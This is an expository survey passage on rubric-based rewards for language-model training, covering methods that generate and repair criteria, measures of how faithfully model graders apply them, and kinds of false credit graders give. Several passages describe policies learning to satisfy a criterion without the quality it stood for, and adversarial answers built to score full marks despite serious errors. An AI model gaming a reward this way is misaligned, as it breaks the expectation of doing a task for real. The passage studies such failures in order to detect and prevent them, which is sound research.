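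Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, found a clearer advantage for human writers. Their annotators wrote about 10 criteria for each general prompt and 18 for each science or mathematics problem. Policies trained on these rubrics beat policies trained on o3-mini's rubrics on seven of nine measures. On the general prompts, the policies trained on human rubrics won 62.2% of comparisons, while those trained on o3-mini's won 52.8%. Adding a fixed set of generic requirements to the human rubrics raised scores slightly on the science and mathematics problems but lowered them on the general prompts.

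### Criteria from preference labels

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, start from pairs of responses that already have a preference label, and work backwards to criteria.

1. They take a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. The pairs come from public datasets, though for some scientific and medical prompts, reward models did the ranking.
2. A language model reads the prompt, both responses and the label. It writes "hard rules" for what the prompt explicitly requires and "principles" for broader qualities such as sound reasoning, the same two tags as in Lambert's museum rubric.
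3. The model then reads the rubric and the two responses again, and predicts which one people preferred. The researchers keep the rubric only if the prediction matches the label.
4. They train one smaller model to write rubrics like the surviving ones, and another to choose between responses with a rubric in hand.

The two 8-billion-parameter models averaged 68.5 across a set of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 61.7 for the best earlier model of similar size.

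The filter in step 3 can pass a useless rubric, because the model can match the label without its help. Random guessing would match the label half the time, and a model that can already tell which response is better would match it more often. The filter also discards rubrics when the model can't reproduce the label. Some of those labels are mistakes, but others may record people's real preferences that the model's judgements don't reflect.

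*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, a method that trains the criterion writer and the grader together. After initial training on examples from *OpenRubrics*, both models are trained with reinforcement learning. The writer produces a rubric from the prompt alone. The grader then reads the rubric and two responses and picks the better response. The reward is 1 if the pick matches the preference label and 0 otherwise.

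The researchers alternate between training the two models. First they freeze the writer and train the grader on saved rubrics, with an extra reward for addressing every criterion before deciding. Then they freeze the grader and train the writer to produce rubrics that lead the grader to the labelled choice. They train the grader first because an untrained grader would make the writer's rewards very noisy. Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7% over earlier methods on reward-model benchmarks.

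The writer's reward doesn't depend on whether a criterion is true, fair or something the rater considered. The writer never reads the responses, so it can't tailor the criteria to a particular pair, but it can learn patterns that hold across the dataset. If longer responses usually win, for example, asking for more detail will often raise the writer's reward, even on prompts where a short answer would be better.

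### Recursive splitting and filtering

Shen and colleagues' method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), automates the kind of splitting that turned "gives good first aid" into three criteria. It needs no preference labels.

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four responses to the prompt, and a model drafts criteria after reading all eight.
2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model treats it as too coarse and proposes two narrower ones.
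3. One filter removes criteria that favour responses from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over those from GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that largely repeat an existing one.
4. Splitting continues until the filters have rejected about 15 proposals.

The average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. To test the rubrics, the researchers had GPT-4o choose between pairs of responses from two benchmarks. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs on difficult questions, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) contains about 10,200 human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site.

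| Rubric | JudgeBench accuracy | PPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after reading sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o judged worse with rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone than with no rubric. Shen and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria that add noise. Ties may also have contributed. Short, coarse rubrics often give two responses the same score, and noise alone would not usually push accuracy below 50%. RRD improved both results, and adjusting the weights for overlap between criteria raised them about three more points. But the method depends heavily on the sample responses. When Llama3.1-8B replaced Gemini as one of their sources, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 54.3%.

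The paper's examples show how splitting can go too far. One user asked for a sales email about website speed, as short as possible and focused on revenue. The first draft of the rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical detail. The final version had 30, including criteria for an analogy, a case study, statistics and the specific technologies involved. It also replaced the word limit with a vaguer criterion about concise language, and no short email could satisfy the whole rubric. Two of the 30 criteria were about search-engine rankings and two about tailoring the email to the recipient's business, so the redundancy filter had missed some repeats. In another example, the prompt was a question about how many apples are left if there are 10 today and someone ate one yesterday. The final rubric rewarded an imaginative story about the apples.

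RRD splits a criterion when most of the responses meet it, which helps explain this. Such a criterion may be too coarse, or the requirement may simply be easy to meet. RRD splits it in either case to find more differences between responses, and in a simple task those differences may be merely decorative. Shen and colleagues recognise this risk and rely on the redundancy filter and the stopping rule to limit it. They also say that the strong-against-weak filter can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, and recommend turning it off in those cases, which seem to include the sales email.

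### New criteria during training

All these rubrics are complete before training starts, so their writers have to guess what the policy will do. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that awards nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. One response adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. Both get full marks because the rubric's writer anticipated neither addition.

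OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training. At each step, the current policy and an earlier version of it each write eight responses to a prompt. A separate model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs and looks for meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns these differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which usually leaves about eight. The grader then scores the responses on the original and new criteria together, and the policy is updated.

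Adding these criteria to human-written rubrics raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, from 46.4% to as much as 55.0%. With a correction for response length, the win rate rose less, from 28.0% to between 30.4% and 31.5%. Comparing two responses also worked better than having o3-mini suggest criteria from one response at a time, which gave a win rate of 48.1% without the length correction.

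Rezaei and colleagues support the idea with a short proof. It assumes that the true value of a response is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. The difference between the update the policy receives and the one it should receive is then at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. However, the proof also assumes that the new criterion belongs to the true list and has the right weight, and in practice o3-mini chooses both the criterion and its weight.

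### Finding defects with adversarial answers

OnlineRubrics finds gaps in the rubric as the policy reveals them during training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the gaps before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, has one model attack the rubric while another repairs it.

In the attack, a model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. In one of the paper's examples, the response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but then places it in Asia. The nosebleed answer that earned 20 out of 20 while calling warfarin an antibiotic would be the same kind of attack. A grader confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate judge, which doesn't rely on the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and serious.

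A model repairs the rubric by rewriting it to catch the defect. The bad response must score lower under the new version, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

Yang and colleagues compared several of these methods on nine sets of response pairs. GPT-4.1-mini graded each response criterion by criterion, and a rubric earned credit when the preferred response scored higher.

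| Source of the rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model writes it directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| RRD, equal weights | 72.1% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |
| *OpenRubrics*, trained writer | 68.0% |
| Rubric-ARM, trained writer | 68.5% |

On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement must have come from better criteria. The attacks also had to be concrete, because average accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects without writing a response. In later training runs with three policies, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

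The low scores for the two trained writers are only weak evidence against them. Each has only 8 billion parameters and was designed to work with a grader that compares two responses. Here they had to supply criteria to an unfamiliar grader that scored one response at a time.

RubricArmor uses the same language model as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so an error that this model doesn't detect can survive every round. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken judge can introduce errors into the rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues include similar attacks in their method, but also measure how real responses from stronger and weaker models score on each criterion. Training on the resulting rubrics gave a HealthBench score 4.5% higher than training on RRD's.

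### Criteria that predict a choice without explaining it

Researchers often judge a rubric by whether it reproduces preference labels, and *OpenRubrics* and Rubric-ARM apply this test when they produce criteria. But a criterion can predict a rater's choice without being the reason for it. The nosebleed response that the labeller preferred recommended the emergency department, but was also full of reassurance and gave no first aid. "Tells them to go to hospital", "is reassuring" and "leaves out first aid" therefore predict the choice equally well.

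More pairs can rule out some explanations, but only if some responses have one feature without the other. If the responses that recommend going to hospital are nearly always the reassuring ones, thousands of labels won't show which quality mattered. For jokes on Reddit, Spangher and colleagues found that "virality/shareability" was one of the strongest criteria. Jokes that seem likely to spread do get more upvotes, but that explains very little about why people find them funny.

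Some preference labels have no underlying reason to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who rate greetings or routine facts often give an answer only because the task requires one. A model that has to explain such a label will still write plausible criteria. Other labels have a poor reason behind them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that projects that collect preferences often leave the criteria unstated, especially for experts, yet even experts take shortcuts when they judge citations. A criterion that accurately described such a shortcut would be bad to train on. Written criteria also don't account for everything that influences evaluators. In the real datasets that *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) examined, a large part of the variation in evaluators' overall judgements could not be explained by any function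 of the criteria scores.

A criterion that merely predicts the preferred response may be good enough for ranking responses like those in the dataset. It is less reliable as a training reward, because the policy can learn to satisfy the criterion without the quality that used to accompany it. For example, it could learn to give reassurance without advice to go to hospital. A reward model trained on the same labels could also learn to reward reassurance alone, but with a rubric, a doctor can see the criterion "is reassuring" and remove it.

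## Measuring whether a grader applies each rule correctly

To measure rule fidelity, researchers have people decide whether each response in a set meets each criterion in its rubric. The grader makes the same decisions without seeing the human verdicts, and the researchers compare the two sets. Each decision is a separate test item, so one response with ten criteria provides ten items.

The comparison treats the human verdicts as correct, so its accuracy depends on how people reach them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items. Of these, 1,615 concern long research reports and 843 concern logs of AI agents working on code. The researchers dropped criteria that depended on taste, that combined several conditions, or that needed outside information. Two groups of annotators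 then labelled every item independently. Their instructions told them to accept paraphrases, to require every mandatory part of a criterion, and not to count a plan as a finished action. The groups disagreed on about 10% of the items, which the researchers rechecked before finalising the labels. The whole process took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item, which helps explain why few such collections exist.

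### Accuracy and its alternatives

Accuracy, the share of items on which the grader gives the correct verdict, can make a poor grader look good when most items have the same correct verdict. In RuVerBench's coding logs, the correct verdict is "met" on 698 of 843 items. A grader that always answered "met" would be 83% accurate on them, though it would never catch a failure.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the grader's accuracy on "met" items and its accuracy on "not met" items. The grader that always answers "met" gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

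Macro-F1 starts from precision and recall. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of the "met" items that the grader identifies. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. If 85% of the correct verdicts are "met", a grader that always answers "met" has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1 for that verdict, which gives an F1 of 0.92. Its F1 for "not met" is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.46.

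Cohen's kappa, like the Krippendorff's alpha that DeepMind used for Sparrow's raters, allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own proportion of "met" verdicts but assigned them at random. In the example, it is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85. The observed agreement is also 0.85, so kappa is 0.

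Compare a grader that reads the responses and gets 80 of the 85 "met" items and 9 of the 15 "not met" items right.

| Measure | Always answers "met" | Reads the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

The two graders look almost equally good on accuracy. The other measures separate them but have limits too. Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the grader, so kappas from different benchmarks are hard to compare. A grader that errs on 5% of "met" items and 5% of "not met" items has a kappa of 0.90 if the two are equally common, but 0.63 if 95% of the items are "met".

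None of these measures shows whether a grader is lenient or strict. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, recommends reporting the two error rates separately and gives an example of why. Zhu assembled 210 short science answers from known statements, so the correct verdicts were known without annotators. Each answer had a ten-point checklist, and Zhu often replaced a missing point with a similar sentence on the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on only 4.7% of the points. But nearly all its errors were false credit, as it accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. The errors also clustered, with 25 of the 85 falling on five of the 130 checklist lines, so a rubric's writer would know which lines to rewrite first.

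### How well graders score

In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had nine experts judge 303 reports from three commercial research systems, using 2,593 human-written criteria. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, judge 4,052 items from financial reports. Tkachenko and colleagues reused more than 3,400 expert verdicts from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional and scientific tasks. The table lists these results alongside RuVerBench's and the score that Sharma and colleagues cite for HealthBench.

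| Test | Graders | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 2025 | HealthBench's own grader | Macro-F1 0.709 |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Macro-F1 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Peng and colleagues, 2026, research reports | 18 models | Balanced accuracy 51.6% to 94.7% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2026, coding logs | 18 models | Balanced accuracy 61.7% to 89.4% |
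| Tkachenko and colleagues, 2026, ProfBench labels | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kappa 0.56 to 0.58 |
| Luan and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro | Kappa 0.69 on average |

The best graders are clearly useful, but the rows don't form a ranking because the tests use different measures and differ in difficulty. RuVerBench's scores are high partly because it removed the criteria that were hardest to judge. Its coding logs are harder to grade than its reports, probably because they average 49,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 7,100, and the evidence for one criterion may be spread over many steps.

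The older tests are still not easy for newer models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three low-priced 2026 models on a sample of HealthBench verdicts. The models matched the raters' majority verdict on 70% to 80% of items.

Average scores also hide how much worse graders do on difficult items. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 items on which four strong models disagreed when grading a whole checklist at once. An item went into an easy set if the four models agreed after judging its criterion on its own. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models read their arguments, and the item went into a hard set if both reached the same verdict. GPT-4o, a common grader, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set, not far above guessing.

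The hard-set figure is approximate because models supplied the labels. People who checked 160 items from both sets agreed with 85% of the labels. OpenAI's o3, one of the reasoning models, has the best balanced accuracy on the hard set, 84.8%, but it helped produce the labels. Even the easy set is harder than ordinary grading, because the researchers removed every criterion on which the four models immediately agreed.

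The wording of the criteria affects scores too. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to a criterion raised macro-F1 by one to three points, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 20.

### Two levels or more

Many rubrics allow partial credit. Sharma and colleagues let people and graders answer "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied", with half the points for partial satisfaction. Macro-F1 averaged 0.55 across the three graders and three research systems, and rose to 0.73 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They conclude that partial credit makes verdicts more ambiguous without better separating good reports from bad ones.

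Some of that difference is arithmetic, because random guessing among three equally common verdicts gives a macro-F1 of about 0.33, compared with 0.50 for two, and merging two verdicts removes any disagreement over which of the two applies. Even so, the two-level graders covered about 46% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, compared with 32% for the three-level graders. People and models seem to find the third level hard to apply consistently.

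Lower agreement on a three-level scale doesn't necessarily make it a worse reward than a two-level scale. Confusing "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" changes the score by half of the criterion's points, whereas a mistake on a two-level scale changes it by all of them. Macro-F1 counts both mistakes as one error each.

Exact agreement can be misleading on longer scales. On Rao and Callison-Burch's set of essays by language learners, which raters had scored on a graded scale, three language models gave the same score as the raters on 14% to 30% of items, while individual raters matched the average of their colleagues on 51%. The models tended to give lower scores than people did. If a grader is harsher by the same amount on every response, nearly all its scores are wrong, but the advantages in GRPO stay the same. On another set, which contained ratings of chatbot replies, a predictor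 that gave fixed scores without reading anything was right 60% of the time, while the three models were right 39% to 55% of the time.

### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

Language models choose words partly at random, so the same grader can give different verdicts on the same item. Researchers measure repeatability by running the grader several times. This needs no human labels, but it doesn't measure correctness, since a grader that always answers "met" is perfectly repeatable.

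Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times on the ProfBench items. Its verdicts agreed between runs on 97.2% of criteria, with an average kappa of 0.943, but its kappa with the experts was 0.581. Most of its disagreements with the experts must therefore recur across runs, which is worse for a reward signal than random error.

A majority vote over several runs removes only a grader's random errors. Peng and colleagues found that most graders improved within three to five votes, particularly on coding logs, and that further votes added little. Repeatability is still worth checking, because noise can make one response in a GRPO group outscore another of equal quality. When Luan and colleagues gave a grader around a hundred criteria in a single prompt, it returned the same verdict in all three runs on 91% of them.

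Some researchers use reliability statistics from educational testing, which also need no correct labels. One is KR-20, which is high when the items on a test tend to separate strong and weak answers in the same way. Zhu calculated it from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the science answers and got 0.522, compared with 0.523 for the correct verdicts. Haiku accepted a tenth of the missing points, yet its score was almost the same as a flawless grader's. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the answers varied in quality. It mainly describes the answers, so measuring how often the grader is wrong requires correct labels.

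### Small and cheap graders

Training needs so many verdicts that researchers rarely use the most accurate grader. Rezaei and colleagues compared graders with human verdicts on two to six responses to each of 1,000 prompts, half general and half expert. The average AUC was 0.811 on the general prompts and 0.768 on the expert ones. The same models offered the best value on both sets, and the researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini to balance agreement against cost.

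A cheaper model can grade as well as a more expensive one. On the ProfBench labels, GPT-5 mini did as well as three larger models. Very small models can fail completely, but their accuracy depends on their age and the task. On RuVerBench's research reports, Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 51.6%, about the same as guessing. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, reached 88.1%, within seven points of the best grader. On the coding logs, it reached only 71.6%, 18 points behind the best grader.

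Grading several criteria in one request saves money, because the grader reads the response only once. This made little difference to accuracy on the research reports, but on the coding logs, every model Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy once a request contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more.

A small model may also hold more information about a criterion than its written verdict reveals. As a language model reads text, it represents that text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a verdict from these numbers while the language model itself stays unchanged. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of getting a verdict from Qwen3 models:

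- The model writes a verdict.
- The researchers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word.
- A probe predicts the verdict from the activations at the end of the prompt.

The table gives macro-F1 on science questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference.

| Parameters | Written verdict | "Yes" or "No" probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
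| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest model with a probe beat the largest without one. Some of this advantage comes from training, since only the probes had learned from GPT-4o's verdicts. Training the whole 1.7-billion-parameter model on those verdicts raised the score of its written verdicts to 0.708, still well below the probe's. Probes lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. On medical rubrics, a probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718, while one trained on medical rubrics scored 0.782.

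Xie and colleagues then used each grader as the reward for training the same policy. GPT-4o scored the untrained policy at 0.232. Training raised this to 0.643 with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and to 0.594 with written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter model. The labels for the probe cost about $2.43. Grading took 2.3 hours of computation with the probe and 25 hours with written verdicts, but the whole training run was only about a fifth shorter with the probe, because much of the grading ran in parallel.

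The larger probes agreed better with GPT-4o in the test but trained worse policies, with scores of 0.588 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.506 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Xie and colleagues suggest that these probes gave too many responses similar, extreme scores, so GRPO had little basis for telling them apart. A grader that does well on a fixed set of responses therefore won't necessarily provide a good reward in training.

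These probes are trained to imitate GPT-4o, so they presumably learn its mistakes too. GPT-4o also scored the final policies, so those scores can't reveal mistakes it shares with the probe. In a blind comparison, people preferred the policy trained with the probe to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases. This supports the claim that training improved the policy, but it doesn't test whether the probe was a better reward than the 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts.

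Companies now sell classifiers that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Rao and Callison-Burch tested one called Jev against their three language models on nine sets of human verdicts. Of the 27 comparisons, Jev was significantly better in four and worse in four. Eleven of the other 19 were inconclusive, so they don't show that Jev was equally accurate. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev.

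Using a cheap grader first and sending only its uncertain verdicts to an expensive one saves money but does little for accuracy, because the graders tend to make the same mistakes. On Jev's most confident mistakes, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% that Rao and Callison-Burch would expect if the errors were unrelated. Combining Jev with a language model improved on the best single grader by at most 2.7 points, even with the cut-offs chosen in hindsight.

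### Human disagreement and the highest useful score

People disagree about criteria too, so no grader can agree perfectly with all of them. Luan and colleagues found that models agreed with analysts (kappa of 0.69) more than pairs of analysts agreed with each other (0.62).

Models could agree with analysts more often than analysts agree with each other, even with the analysts' verdicts as the standard, if the models made fewer mistakes. Pairs of analysts agreed on 81% of items, and models agreed with analysts on 85%. If every item has a correct verdict and everyone errs independently, these rates imply that analysts are right about 89% of the time and models about 94%. Those assumptions are strong, since the analysts may share misunderstandings or hold different but defensible standards.

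On the same assumption, a perfect grader would agree with any one analyst only 89% of the time, because the analyst would be wrong the rest of the time, and with the majority of three analysts about 97% of the time. A grader's score is therefore limited by how often the labels are right, which is usually more often than two people agree. Rao and Callison-Burch also caution that an individual rater's score isn't an upper limit for a grader.

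RuVerBench may have little room left to measure improvement in graders. Measured against the final labels, the two groups of annotators averaged 94.5% balanced accuracy on research reports and 90.5% on coding logs. The best graders reached 94.7% and 89.4%. At that level, a higher score could mean better grading or a closer match to mistakes in the labels. The researchers rechecked only the items on which the groups disagreed, so any label that both groups got wrong remains uncorrected.

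Sharma and colleagues found a larger gap, with the best agreement among people at least 12 to 17 points above that of their graders. The choice of people also matters. When non-experts relabelled 367 of the ProfBench criteria, their kappa with the experts was 0.281, while GPT-5 mini's on the same criteria was 0.455. Non-experts are therefore poorly suited to checking a grader on such material, since they would often mark it wrong when it agreed with the experts.

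Disagreement is also concentrated in particular items. In the financial reports, the three analysts were unanimous and so were the three models on 2,867 of the 4,052 items, and on those items the two groups gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. On the remaining 29%, at least one analyst or model disagreed with the rest of its group, either because someone missed the correct verdict or because the criterion was too unclear to determine one.

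## Misread rules and unclear rules

When a grader and a person disagree about a criterion, the grader may have misread it, or the criterion may allow both verdicts. A better grader can fix a misreading, but somebody has to decide what an unclear criterion means. The most detailed evidence on misreadings comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who collected 53,447 cases of false credit.

### Kinds of false credit

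The cases come from four training runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the policy answer the same 300 test questions and regraded its answers with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The grader's verdict of "met" counted as false credit if all three panel models answered "not met". Because the questions stayed the same, one criterion can account for several cases.

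Models also did most of the sorting. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the grader's explanation and the panel's three explanations, then wrote one sentence on why the grader had gone wrong. It was told not to mention the subject matter, so that mistakes about medicine and chemistry could be grouped together. The researchers derived three kinds of false credit, each with two subtypes, from these sentences, and GPT-5.4-nano sorted the cases into these categories.

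In 36.0% of the cases, the grader gave credit for meeting only part of a compound criterion, in 34.6% for content that the response only implies, and in 29.4% for a match that is too loose. The table illustrates each subtype with an invented answer about the father's nosebleed, and some of the criteria are also new.

| Kind | What the grader overlooks | Share | Criterion | Response that gets false credit |
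|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | A required part is missing | 32.9% | Says to lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose | "Pinch the soft part of his nose." |
| Compound | The list is too short | 3.1% | Names three signs that call for an ambulance | Names two signs |
| Implied | The response never states the claim | 17.9% | Mentions that warfarin increases bleeding | "Since he takes warfarin, keep an eye on him." |
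| Implied | The required reason is missing | 16.6% | Says not to stop warfarin without medical advice, and why | "Don't stop the warfarin unless a doctor tells you to." |
| Loose | The response gives a related but different idea | 8.3% | Says to pinch the soft part of the nose | "Pinch the bony bridge of his nose." |
| Loose | Only the topic matches | 21.1% | Tells them to seek urgent care now | "Some nosebleeds need medical attention." |

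The kinds overlap. A criterion that asks for a piece of advice and the reason for it is also compound, so the cases with a missing reason could just as well count as partial credit. Partial credit would then account for 52.6% of the total.

The graders made these mistakes despite explicit instructions. Under their prompt, the answer was "met" only if the response satisfied every part of a criterion, except that when a criterion listed examples after "such as", "for example" or "including", one example was enough. A rubric writer who doesn't know about this exception could easily write a criterion that lets incomplete responses pass. If the criterion is "gives first aid, including leaning forward and pinching the nose", a grader that follows the prompt exactly would pass a response that only mentions leaning forward.

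The classification leaves out the opposite mistake, refusing credit that a response has earned, which is also common. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical answers from the untrained policy and wrongly refused it in 6.8%, measured against the panel's majority vote.

### How far the pattern generalises

The weak grader produced about seven times as many cases as the strong one, but the three kinds appeared in nearly the same proportions for both. The proportions also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore suggest that the mistakes reflect "fundamental limitations of rubric verification" rather than the weaknesses of a particular model.

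That inference seems too strong. The two graders worked from the same prompt and rubrics, which alone could produce similar proportions. Suppose 60% of the criteria are compound, and a grader is equally likely to misjudge any criterion. About 60% of its errors will then fall on compound criteria, however accurate the grader is. To show that compound criteria are especially hard, the researchers would need to compare error rates on compound and simple criteria, which the shares don't provide. Both graders are also OpenAI models, and the same two OpenAI models described and sorted all the errors.

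The way the researchers found the cases also weakens the claim. They included a case only if a panel of three other language models, given the same prompt, judged the criterion unmet. If the panel was right, current models can avoid all of these mistakes. A limitation shared by all model graders would more likely appear in cases where the panel also gave false credit, which this method can't detect.

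The panel may also have been wrong. The researchers compared the graders with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using answers from older GPT-4 models. The panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 on a 100-point scale. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. When it accepted a criterion that the panel rejected, the panel may have been too strict. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so this doubt applies mainly to the strong grader's cases, which were roughly an eighth of the total.

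The stability across subjects and over training still suggests that people who check a grader should look for missing parts, unstated claims and answers that merely stay on topic. But some supposed misreadings may be disputes about how strict a criterion is. Many readers would say that "because he takes warfarin, the bleeding may be hard to stop" mentions that warfarin increases bleeding, although a strict grader could call the claim merely implied.

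### A missing citation in the Thai bar exam

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows that graders can agree on what an answer contains and still score it very differently. Three trained bar examiners and 26 language models scored the same 15 essay answers to Thai law questions written for a mock exam. Each grader worked from the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's essay.

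The regulation combines a judgement of the final answer with a judgement of the reasoning. If the final answer is correct, the score out of ten depends on the quality of the reasoning:

- Unusable: 0 to 1.
- Some acceptable reasoning: 2 to 5.
- Acceptable: 5 to 6.
- Good: 7 to 8.
- Very good: 9 to 10.

One question was whether a supplier could demand payment from a company for refrigerators. The reference answer relied on Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, an exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing that section. The regulation doesn't specify how much to deduct for this omission.

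| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The first candidate argued from good faith but cited other sections. Examiner A treated the missing citation as decisive and put the reasoning in the "unusable" band. B and C thought the argument covered the substance of the section and put it in the "good" band. The three models in the table chose "acceptable", and their explanations for all three essays named the missing section. So the graders noticed the same omission but disagreed about how much it mattered.

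These three essays account for most of the examiners' disagreement. Over all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models. Without the three essays, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. On the other 12 answers, Examiner A averaged 5.5, compared with 6.25 for B and 6.08 for C, so A wasn't simply harsh.

Other models in the study did misread the regulation. GPT-5.4 Mini described the reasoning in the three essays as wrong or incomplete, but it gave them 7.5 or 8, in the band for good reasoning, because the conclusion was right. The regulation scores reasoning separately, so essays that fit the model's description don't belong in that band. Examiner A's low scores don't contradict the regulation in this way.

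Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on the three essays, three averaged between 3 and 5, and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.33. None consistently scored them as A did. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that models converge on the majority's reading. Their cut-off of 5 is generous, since four of the 22 averaged below 6, the lowest score that B or C gave. But almost no model followed A's reading. They also point out that choosing the grader that agrees best with a human panel favours the majority's reading, and that the resulting agreement score doesn't show that the regulation allowed another.

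The study had three examiners and three disputed essays, so it can't show how common A's reading is among Thai examiners. The researchers skipped the joint practice session in which examiners might have settled the question, because they wanted to measure the disagreement in a benchmark that relies on experts who haven't agreed on a standard.

### Labels that follow unwritten conventions

The Thai examiners and models had the same written materials, but in many datasets the people who supply the labels know things that a model grader isn't told. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect this because the classifier Jev, like their three language models, mostly gave lower scores than people did on graded scales. They suggest that the people followed conventions missing from the criteria, while the models may have applied the words as written.

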